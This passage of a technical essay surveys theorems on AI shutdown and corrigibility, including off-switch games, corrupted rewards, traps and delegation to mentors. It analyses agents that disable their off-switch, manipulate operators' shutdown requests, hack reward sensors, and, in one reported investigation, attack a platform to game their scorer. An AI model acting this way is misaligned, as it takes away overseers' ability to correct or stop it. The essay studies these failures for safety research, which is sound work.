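Developers could avoid most of this effort by collecting only situations in which the agent could tamper. For an error rate of 1% in those situations, the formula gives about 70,000 examples, roughly the number of such situations among the 7 billion random examples. But the guarantee would cover only situations drawn in the same way. The developers would also have to recognize every kind of tampering well enough to collect examples of it, and the indirect argument was meant to make that unnecessary.

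## Whether tampering lowers the score

So far we have assumed that tampering lowers the agent's reward. An agent with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, usually gains by tampering. Developers could write a penalty into the score, but they would first have to define every kind of tampering. *The Off-Switch Game* suggests a way to get the penalty without writing it down. If an agent's goal is to do what a person wants, and it isn't sure what that is, it can lose reward by preventing her from correcting it.

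### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action. It can act at once without giving the human a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off-switch. It can announce the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Suppose the action is worth 10 to her with probability p and −10 otherwise. She knows which, but makes the wrong choice with probability e. The robot's expected rewards are

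acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

deferring: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e.

Deferring therefore beats acting by 10(1 − p) − 10e. If p is 0.6 and the human never errs, deferring is worth 6 and acting is worth 2, a difference of 4. If p is 0.95, the difference is only 0.5, and a 5% error rate reduces it to zero. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

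The general theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* is that, whatever the robot believes, deferring to a human who never errs is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If lightning operated the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting, because it would learn nothing about what the human wants. People would sometimes want a robot to bypass a human who might make a mistake, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

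### What happens as the robot learns

The robot loses less by ignoring the human as it learns, which is a problem for the indirect argument. Suppose the human never errs and the robot's expected regret is at most 0.1, compared with the best it could do given what it knows. By the R/Δ calculation, the chance that it bypasses her is at most 2.5% when p is 0.6 and 20% when p is 0.95. When p is 0.99, the robot loses only 0.1 by ignoring her, so the bound places no limit on that chance.

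People want an off-switch partly in case the robot's 99% confidence is a mistake and the action would be bad more often than one time in a hundred.

A regret bound that holds in every possible world gives somewhat better protection. Disabling the switch and acting causes a regret of 10 in a world where the action is bad, and none in a world where it is good. As long as the robot can't tell these worlds apart, it has to behave the same way in both, so a regret bound of 0.1 limits the chance of bypassing the human to 1% in both. Once it has evidence that the action is good, it may disable the switch every time and still satisfy the bound, because the bound only limits disobedience that is harmful.

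Designers could keep the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, but *The Off-Switch Game* finds that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many options. Even an uncertain robot might disable its switch if it has a better way to find out what the human wants. It could get the information that way and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that nobody can infer both what people want and how rational they are from their behaviour without further assumptions. Yet the robot must estimate both to decide whether to defer.

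The game also lasts only one round. If the robot could help the human for a hundred rounds, being switched off after a bad first proposal would prevent it from helping in the other ninety-nine. It might conclude that staying on and proposing something else would be better for her, unless she had a way to reject a proposal without switching it off.

### Misleading answers

Even a very small error rate in the human's answers can remove the incentive to defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice's answer always matches her preferences, there is a 90% chance that she says yes, in which case the booking is worth 45 on average, so asking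 is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2%.

Alice's answer might mislead Rob because the phone line is bad, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Neth points out that with any error rate above zero, Rob will stop deferring if he is confident enough.

*The Off-Switch Game* likens deferring to getting free information, which under standard assumptions never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Neth shows that deferring can be worth less than free information. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7 to Rob, because it means accepting Alice's answer. Hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel either way. An agent that values information might therefore listen to a "no" and go ahead anyway.

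Some agents might not value the information. The standard result that agents value information assumes that the agent maximizes expected reward and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is often too hard to compute, and an advanced agent may realize that its own updating could go wrong. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes prefer not to know, because evidence can mislead them. Some agents that use a set of probability distributions instead of one also sometimes prefer not to know. This could matter for Kosoy, whose more recent theory uses such sets.

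Rob may be right to ignore an unreliable answer, but Neth argues that this is reassuring only if Rob's initial beliefs are sensible. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, but if people's answers can be misleading, designers have to specify the right initial beliefs instead, which may be just as hard.

A bonus for deferring would be a partial remedy in the first game. Acting never beats deferring by more than 10e, so a bonus slightly larger than 10e would restore the incentive to defer at any level of confidence. With a 5% error rate, the bonus would have to be just over 0.5. But it would have to grow with the stakes, and someone would have to define deferring. This makes the proposal similar to the separate deference score that Nayebi uses.

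### When the agent's model is wrong

The robot in the off-switch game may be uncertain about the person's reward function, but the true one is among the possibilities it allows for. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers what happens if the programmers have made a mistake. The off-switch game is based on CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a person's reward function by interacting with her.

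In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half, while a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. The agent has to find out which kind of user it has. But there is a 10% chance that a sign error in its code makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty agent always takes the risky action, because it values that action at either 2 or 54 and the safe one at 1. As a result, the user loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Since she can't get more than 2 in any other case, her average is negative whatever she does.

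A shutdown button doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey it. The faulty agent is still uncertain about the user and can learn from her instructions, but it prefers to carry on under every hypothesis it considers.

The result changes if the programmers hard-code the agent to obey the button. The user can then recommend the safe action and switch the agent off if it takes the risky one. This earns her 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one, which averages 0.9. But if the agent can avoid the situations in which the button works, a faulty agent will, and the average is negative again.

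Carey also tests a simple version of Armstrong's correction, in which the agent scores as high by shutting down as by continuing. The agent allows shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly lower its score, but avoids the button if that would slightly raise its score, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else.

In this example, tampering lowers the true score by a lot. The indirect argument fails because the regret bound assumes that the agent's hypothesis class contains the true reward function, and here it doesn't. Carey concludes that the theorems about the off-switch game are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He recommends making shutdown depend on one small, verified component, so that it still works if the agent's beliefs or reward function are wrong.

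### When the agent knows more than the human

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

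| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always asks before running the code. If the user has version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average over all four cases is 1. The AI and the user do better if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. She then approves only if she has version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75.

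An AI that always asks the user and defers to her has a regret of 0.75 compared with this arrangement. A regret bound below 0.75 would rule out this AI, even though it shares the user's goal and she makes no mistakes.

Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. If the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, changes that seem likely to make the AI defer more can make it defer less. In a variant of the example, the user sees only the first digit of her version number. Letting her see the whole number raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the AI then defers on only one of the two kinds of code instead of both. Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less often. Letting it send more messages can have the same effect, and in one construction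 a single extra message turns an AI that always defers into one that almost never does.

This happens partly because a request for permission conveys information. If the AI runs one kind of code without asking, the user can infer that a request concerns the other kind. When she or the AI gets new information, the most useful meaning for a request may change. But Garber and colleagues find that similar problems arise even if she ignores what the request implies.

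Always deferring becomes optimal again if the AI can tell her everything it has observed. That is plausible if it has observed only a few lines of code, but less so if it knows far more than anyone could read. The model also assumes that asking has no downside. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human attention as limited and studies when to use it, without relying on the AI being uncertain about what people want.

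### A guarantee that covers every preference

Carey and Everitt (2023) give the clearest positive answer to Byrnes's question. In *Human Control*, they prove that a certain kind of performance guarantee implies obedience.

In their model, an agent acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent acts again. It then either shuts down, along with any agents it has built, or keeps running. The theorem uses three definitions:

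- A policy is *obedient* if the agent would be certain to shut down whenever the human requested it, including in situations where she would not normally do so.
- A policy *ensures vigilance* if the human always requests shutdown when, given what she can observe, she would expect to be worse off if the agent continued. An agent that hid a harmful plan from her could fail this test.
- A policy is *non-obstructive* for a set of changes in the human's preferences and behaviour if, after any of them, the same policy still gives her at least as good an outcome on average as forcing the agent to shut down.

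A change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant in every case where she was vigilant before. According to the theorem, a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every such change.

The proof that non-obstruction implies obedience constructs, for any disobedient policy, a human whom it would harm. Suppose that in a situation that comes up 10% of the time, the agent would ignore one shutdown request in a thousand. The proof changes the human so that she always requests shutdown in that situation and being disobeyed has a value of −α to her, where α is large. Everything else, including the policy, stays the same. If the agent is worth 10 to her in the other 90% of cases and shutdown is worth 0, her average outcome is 9 − α/10,000. With α at 100,000, that is −1, so she would be better off if someone forced the agent to shut down. The formal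 lemma only states that the average can fall below zero, but the proof sets no limit on α, so the average can be arbitrarily low.

A proof that an agent benefits people across all these preferences would therefore also show that it is obedient. The result also supports Kosoy's idea that a guarantee about outcomes can rule out every method of disobedience at once.

To rule out tampering with the off-switch, though, the guarantee has to cover a range of possible preferences, including those of people who care about being obeyed, and not just one person's actual preferences. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's shutdown requests and then does the opposite of what she asks. If it has correctly worked out what she wants, it still shuts down whenever it should. But a user who only wanted to be obeyed would get −1 on average from this chatbot, compared with 0 from shutting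 it down.

An ordinary regret bound is also weaker, because it allows some shortfall and usually assumes that rewards lie in a fixed range. Suppose disobedience can leave the human worse off by at most M, the guarantee allows her to end up B worse off than with forced shutdown, and the agent benefits her by at most G in all other cases. The chance that she requests shutdown and the agent ignores her is then at most (B + G)/M. If B is 5, G is 9 and M is 1,400, this limit is 1%. The limit reaches zero only if M can be arbitrarily large.

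However, forced shutdown is an easy benchmark, because an agent can meet it under any preferences by immediately switching itself off. A separate guarantee therefore has to ensure that the agent is useful.

The theorem also leaves two loopholes that Carey and Everitt acknowledge. An agent could make itself indispensable, so that shutting it down would do serious harm and a vigilant human would have no reason to request it. They close this loophole by also requiring that the human always be able to shut the agent down without ending up worse off than some neutral level. The agent could also manipulate people in other ways if it did enough good to compensate. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

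Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm under which an agent does its task as well as it can while remaining obedient, keeping the human vigilant and keeping shutdown harmless. But the last two conditions refer to the human's true preferences, which the agent would have to learn in practice. An agent that already knew them could act on them directly and would have much less need for instructions.

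### Learned scores

When developers can't write down what they want, they often train a reward model, a program that learns from examples to score outcomes. They then train the agent to get high scores from it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, examines whether a reward model that does well in testing leads to an agent with low regret. If the reward model's average test error is low enough, the agent's regret is low even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic data sets on which the error stays within that level and the agent's regret is still high.

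Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, and a reward model scores every ordinary action correctly but gives disabling the off-switch 1 when it should give −1. If one test example in 10,000 involves disabling the switch, the average error is only 0.0002. But an agent that looks for the highest score may disable the switch at every opportunity. If the best ordinary action is worth 0.9, the agent loses 1.9 each time it does this. An average error below 0.0002 would rule out this mistake, but if only one test example in 10 million involved the switch, the error would have to be a thousand times smaller to rule it out.

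This happens because training shifts the agent towards the highest-scoring actions, including any that the reward model has overrated. Developers often try to limit this by penalizing the agent for moving too far from a trusted policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* reports that similar problems remain even with this penalty.

In the indirect argument, an agent can therefore have low regret on its learned score and high regret on the score its developers intended. We can infer little about tampering from a theorem about the learned score unless someone also shows that the two scores match on tampering.

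### Corrupt rewards

An agent may also change the score it receives. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a cleaning robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which makes the sensor always read the maximum. The observed reward is then 1, while the true reward may be 0. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarizes an investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research into hundreds of AI agents that attacked the platform Hugging Face. According to the summary, the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

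Everitt and colleagues measure regret in true reward, the kind the indirect argument depends on. They first prove that if any true reward function and any kind of corruption are possible, no agent can do well in every case. Each world has a counterpart in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, and a different pattern of corruption makes everything look the same to the agent. An agent that earns 80 units of true reward over 100 steps in one world earns 20 in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

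The result is unsurprising, because without some assumption the observed reward could be unrelated to the true one. But reasonable assumptions may not be enough either. Everitt and colleagues next assume that only a few states are corrupt, that there are no traps and that many states have high rewards. They study an agent designed to account for corruption and maximize true reward. After visiting every state, it generally settles on the one that seems best. In another world that looks identical to the agent, that state may be corrupt and have the lowest true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent can lose 0.99 units of reward per step forever, out of a maximum of 1.

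An agent can do better if it can learn about a state without being in it. The robot finds out about the shower only by standing there, where its sensor is faulty. It could instead learn about the shower from a supervisor or a written account while it is in the kitchen. If at most two states give false reports and the robot can get reports about the shower from five different states, at least three are true, so it can trust the majority. A single report from a state known to be safe, such as the developers' laboratory, is also enough. If one of these conditions holds for every state, the robot can learn the true rewards and achieve sublinear regret.

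For an off-switch, this suggests having people judge descriptions of tampering before the agent can influence their judgment. If the agent learns only from the approval it receives after tampering, that approval may come from an operator it has already manipulated. However, the majority argument assumes that most reports are correct. That may be plausible for faulty sensors, but people may consistently misjudge the same kind of tampering wherever the agent asks them about it.

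Everitt and colleagues also find that quantilization can help when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, even if the agent never learns which states are corrupt.

The sublinear regret bound assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover an agent that tampers in a way it can never undo.

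## Guarantees when some mistakes are irreversible

An agent that erases the software behind its off-switch may be unable to restore it. Such an act may be a trap, and the usual regret bounds assume there are no traps. The second premise of the indirect argument, the regret bound, may therefore not hold.

### Why unknown traps rule out a regret bound

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent chooses between two actions on its first step. In the first environment, one action leads to high reward forever, say 1 unit per step, and the other leads to no reward forever. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent knows all of this except which environment it is in.

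Suppose the agent picks the first action with probability p and then runs for T more steps. Its expected regret is (1 − p)T in the environment where the first action is right, and pT in the other. These add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one environment. No algorithm can therefore have a sublinear regret bound that covers both environments, even though the hypothesis class has only two members and contains the true environment. More data wouldn't help, because the first informative observation comes after the irreversible step.

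An off-switch can pose the same problem. Without other information, an agent might think it possible that disabling the switch ruins everything, and equally possible that leaving it in place does.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, writes that instead of assuming there are no traps, theorists often divide the agent's life into episodes. They then either reset the environment after each episode or, as with external regret, don't count the lasting harm from earlier actions. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for a spaceship or a surgical robot.

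### Doing as well as possible from here on

A weaker guarantee can cover environments with traps. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider an agent that might be in any deterministic environment a computer program could produce. After a history h, let V\*(h) be the maximum discounted reward the agent could still get, and V(h) the discounted reward it will get under its own policy, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if V\*(h) − V(h) goes to zero over time in every such environment. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the difference's average over time goes to zero in every such environment. A weakly optimal agent can go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

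Both definitions compare the agent with the best that is still possible. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that led itself into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal, since no policy could do better there.

Even so, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent with a deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, at least if a program can compute how much the agent discounts the future. In their example, the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". In another environment, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". An agent that has stopped making long runs will never discover that reward.

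An agent that acts partly at random can do better. If it explores on step t with probability 1/t, exploration becomes rarer, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops exploring for good. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, Inq, that also explores at random. Inq considers "expeditions", which are plans of various lengths chosen to teach it as much as possible about its environment. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore. Because its starting beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, it explores less and less, and its predictions about every course of action become accurate. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided it doesn't become more and more farsighted over time.

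### Destroyed or incapacitated

A year later, the same three researchers proved that this kind of guarantee is dangerous (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*). For any event E, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either makes E happen at some point or loses access to it, meaning that recognizable opportunities to cause E, with at least some fixed chance of success, stop coming up. If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". The researchers chose that word because an advanced agent in the real world with no way to destroy itself would have lost much of its normal ability to act.

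The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", where the agent could get almost the highest possible reward forever. Suppose the agent has tried some plan ten times and then gives up on it, though it keeps getting the chance to try again. Everything it has seen also fits another computable environment, in which the eleventh try brings the highest reward forever. If the agent's policy is worth 0.8, it would fall 0.2 short of the optimum in that environment every time it passed up the chance. It would not be asymptotically optimal there, so it has to try an eleventh time and, by the same reasoning, a twelfth.

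An agent that repeatedly tries everything will also repeatedly try whatever can destroy it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand. Nearly the same result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but it requires opportunities for such attempts to take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

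Since E can be any event, it can be the agent permanently disabling its off-switch. Such an agent will eventually do this if three conditions hold:

- Its guarantee covers every computable environment.
- It can't get nearly perfect rewards forever.
- It keeps getting recognizable chances to disable the switch, with some minimum probability of success.

A strong enough performance guarantee can require an agent to tamper with its off-switch, which is the opposite of the indirect argument's conclusion. Unlike in the coffee argument, the agent doesn't need a goal that shutdown would interfere with. It tries the switch because it can't rule out that disabling it once more might lead to heaven. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes, and people could prevent it by putting the switch permanently out of the agent's reach.

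Requiring only near-optimal performance may not help. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an agent, AIQI, that is guaranteed to eventually come within ε of the best possible value. But if ε is 0.05 and an agent's policy is worth 0.8, ignoring a possible heaven worth 1 could leave it 0.2 short, which is more than ε allows, so the same argument applies.

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. Hutter's AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment and maximizes its expected reward, may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming. At first, the second action is worth trying, because a policy that tries it once has a value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for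 one that never does. If the agent tries it on step 100 and gets 0, the value of trying again later is at most about 0.46, so it stops trying.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never found out, and it bothered him that he might be missing out. He was sensible not to try it, but he already had good beliefs about falling. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) observes that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior. An agent's knowledge of which acts are irreversible therefore has to come from something other than experiment.

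### Kosoy's delegating agent

Kosoy proposes getting this knowledge from people. For any task that people can do, somebody already knows enough to avoid the traps, but much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can therefore hand over any step to a mentor and observe what the mentor does and what happens next.

In every state, the mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and she must take one of the best long-term actions with probability greater than some ε. She can otherwise perform badly. When the choice is among slot machines, even a mentor who picks at random would qualify, because no single mistake destroys long-term value.

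The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it currently thinks each one is.
2. It works out the best action under that hypothesis.
3. It takes the action only if, under every hypothesis still on its list, the mentor might take it too. Otherwise it delegates.
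4. It updates its probabilities after every step and permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

The agent doesn't need to have seen the mentor take an action in exactly the same state, because it can generalize through its hypotheses. It can also outperform the mentor, who may take the best action only occasionally, while the agent can take it every time.

Kosoy proves that if the agent cares about roughly the next H steps, its regret grows at most as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps loses up to 1,000 units of reward, or 10% of the total, and delegates about 10 times. With a horizon of 100 million steps, it loses up to a million units, or 1% of the total, and delegates about 100 times.

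The constants in the bound are large, though. With a hundred hypotheses, four actions and a mentor who chooses a best action at least a tenth of the time, the horizon must exceed 64 trillion steps before the worst-case regret bound is smaller than the total available reward. That is about two million years at one step per second, and the calculation leaves out one unspecified constant. A safety case would rely on the bound, even though the algorithm may do far better.

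### Matching a mentor in any computable environment

Kosoy's theorem covers only environments with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent. To cover every computable environment, Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor act. Mentee has a probability distribution over environments and another over policies the mentor might be following. It estimates how much it would learn by watching the mentor for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the actions it believes will bring the most reward.

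In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor goes to zero. This assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that its horizon is bounded. The theorem gives no rate of convergence for either result.

Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximate version of Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid, where an agent that fell into a trap lost 30 units on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

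Mentee explores safely, but when it acts on its own beliefs, it can still enter a trap that it wrongly thinks is harmless. Its guarantee also sets a minimum reward but doesn't restrict how Mentee earns it. If disabling the off-switch earned more than the mentor earns by leaving it alone, Mentee could disable it and still meet the guarantee.

### Limiting the total chance of catastrophe

In their work on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues change what the agent tries to maximize. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent maximizes the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for a thousand rounds. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through every round minus the agent's. They want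 this total regret to go to zero as the number of rounds grows, whereas a sublinear bound only requires the average regret per round to go to zero.

Access to a mentor isn't enough to guarantee that an agent avoids catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that in general, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help in another. If there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times can only guess in at least 9,000 of the sections. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

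The positive result needs two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are never fatal. The second is local generalization, meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance d apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other changes the chance of survival by at most L × d, for some constant L.

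The algorithm combines a standard learning method, which keeps mistakes rare, with a check for unfamiliar situations, which limits the harm from each mistake. It proposes an action based on what it has learned about the mentor, then looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor, when asked, chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the algorithm asks for help.

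If n numbers describe each situation, then over T rounds regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of rounds on which the agent asks for help shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With one number and a million rounds, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 percentage point below the mentor's, and it asks for help on a tenth of rounds. With ten numbers, the same results take 10^42 rounds. A camera image has millions of numbers, so the theorem mainly shows that such a guarantee is possible in principle.

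Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions permanently change the environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that it can, even with infinitely many states. The paper measures regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same start, so an agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven loses a unit of reward on nearly every step. The proof splits the agent's loss into what it loses by reaching worse states than the mentor and what it loses by choosing worse actions in those states. If an algorithm's total regret in the catastrophe model is at most R, its loss of reward over T steps is at most (T + 1) × R. If R is 1%, the agent loses at most about 10,000 units in a million steps.

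Ignoring constants and logarithms, both the loss and the number of requests for help grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is only just sublinear when n is large. The agent also has to see the full state and measure perfectly how similar it is to earlier states. Unlike Kosoy's theorem, this one compares the agent with the mentor and doesn't guarantee that the agent will do better.

Later work varies both the mentor and the environment. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act instead. Sublinear regret is then possible when situations arrive independently from one distribution, but not when every situation is far from anything familiar. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* again considers very general environments, using a pessimistic variant of AIXI. This agent hands over to a mentor at random times, and also whenever it loses confidence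 that it can get close to the highest reward. It never starts exploring on its own, and if its mentors are safe, it avoids actions that they would avoid.

### Does this solve tampering or assume it away?

Kosoy has applied her approach directly to tampering. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier, more technical account of the approach, allows for corrupt states, in which the reward signal and the mentor are no longer reliable. According to MIRI, nothing will ever tamper with the agent's reward or advice channel if certain assumptions hold, including that an uncorrupted mentor never leads the agent into a corrupt state. Kosoy conceded that her requirements were unrealistic for humans, because they assume that the mentor can already avoid any catastrophe.

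Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned how much this achieves. He thought an AI was very unlikely to do something catastrophic and irreversible by accident, and worried more about an AI that deliberately works against people. Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes can also be seen as results of ignorance. For example, an agent that hacks its reward channel doesn't know which states are corrupt. An agent might also come to believe a harmful hypothesis that predicts correctly until a false prediction would cause irreversible damage. At that point the agent's hypotheses differ on what is safe, so it delegates to the mentor, whose action is evidence against the harmful hypothesis.

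Shah then objected that the agent still maximizes a fixed reward function. He didn't see much progress if it avoids reward hacking only because the mentor never goes near it. Kosoy agreed that the algorithm works by keeping the agent out of corrupt states. In effect, she again treated corruption as a trap that gives no reward. She asked whether an agent ought to explore a state in which someone has scrambled a person's brain to make them give high rewards. Shah agreed that it shouldn't, but objected instead that the main difficulty seemed to be finding the right set of hypotheses. Kosoy expected any highly capable AI to need a good model of people anyway, so she thought safety added little to that problem. Shah suspected that far more hypotheses would support capable behaviour than behaviour that is both capable and safe.

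He also gave the example of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and that builds a complicated gadget, which the mentor doesn't realize is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy answered that a careful mentor wouldn't build something she didn't understand, so the AI couldn't either. To keep this from being too restrictive, the mentor could write out her reasoning before acting on a complicated plan, and the AI would have to do the same, using explanations that the mentor might have written. Kosoy admitted that this isn't enough, because the AI could give every argument for a plan and none against it, but she hoped that some form of debate would help.

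Finally, Shah asked whether the method is just a more efficient way of having a human review everything the AI does. Kosoy said the current version more or less is. She wants a softer version that limits how far the AI may depart from the mentor's behaviour, much as quantilization does.

Shah seems right that the theorem assumes that the mentor avoids tampering. The theorem still proves that the agent will avoid the same things as the mentor while asking her less and less often and, in Kosoy's version, doing better than she does. But the mentor has to avoid every form of tampering, including any that she wouldn't recognize.

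### If the mentor never touches the switch

Suppose the mentor would not disable the off-switch in any state. In the catastrophe model, the payoff can be the probability that the switch survives each round. The guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, and the algorithm never sees the payoffs, so nobody has to include the switch in the agent's score. The total chance that the agent disables the switch goes to zero. Unlike the R/Δ bound, this guarantee doesn't depend on how much reward the agent would lose by tampering.

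The weak point is the measure of similarity. Deleting an old log file and deleting the file that runs the off-switch may look almost the same to the agent. If it treats them as similar, it may tamper with the off-switch by deleting its file, because deleting the log file was safe.

Kosoy's agent disables the switch only if it has wrongly dropped the true hypothesis. If it starts with N equally probable hypotheses, the average chance of this mistake is at most about η × N. For a hundred hypotheses and a threshold η of one in a million, that is 1 in 10,000. But a low threshold makes the agent slow to rule out hypotheses. With four actions and the mentor described earlier, the theorem then allows for on the order of 64 million delegations.

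Kosoy's assumptions also conflict with each other. Suppose an operator reaches for the switch, and the agent would earn 1 unit of reward per step by blocking her and nothing after shutdown. Under that reward function, letting her press the switch destroys long-term value, so a mentor who lets her breaks the first condition and the theorem no longer applies. Designers could fix this by treating every state with a disabled switch as corrupt, so that blocking the operator also earns nothing, but they would then have to specify which states those are. The catastrophe model avoids the conflict because its mentor doesn't have to be good at earning reward.

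Protecting the switch this way also requires that the mentor never disconnect it. The rule depends only on whether the mentor might take an action, not on how often. If the mentor is a technician who occasionally disconnects the switch to repair it, Kosoy's agent may conclude that disconnecting it is safe, and do so whenever that earns more reward in the same state.

A mentor who never touches the switch can still tamper with it, because tampering includes influencing the person who would press it. Mentors talk to operators, and a mentor who sometimes persuades an operator to let a job finish shows the agent that persuasion is allowed.

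## Guarantees when the true environment is outside the hypothesis class

Kosoy's delegating agent is safe as long as it keeps the true hypothesis on its list. A realistic agent's list may never have included that hypothesis, because the world is larger than the agent and contains other agents. The agent's regret bound then covers a set of environments that doesn't include its own. One might still hope that an agent that does well in a broad enough class of environments will do reasonably well elsewhere.

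### A policy with one bad habit

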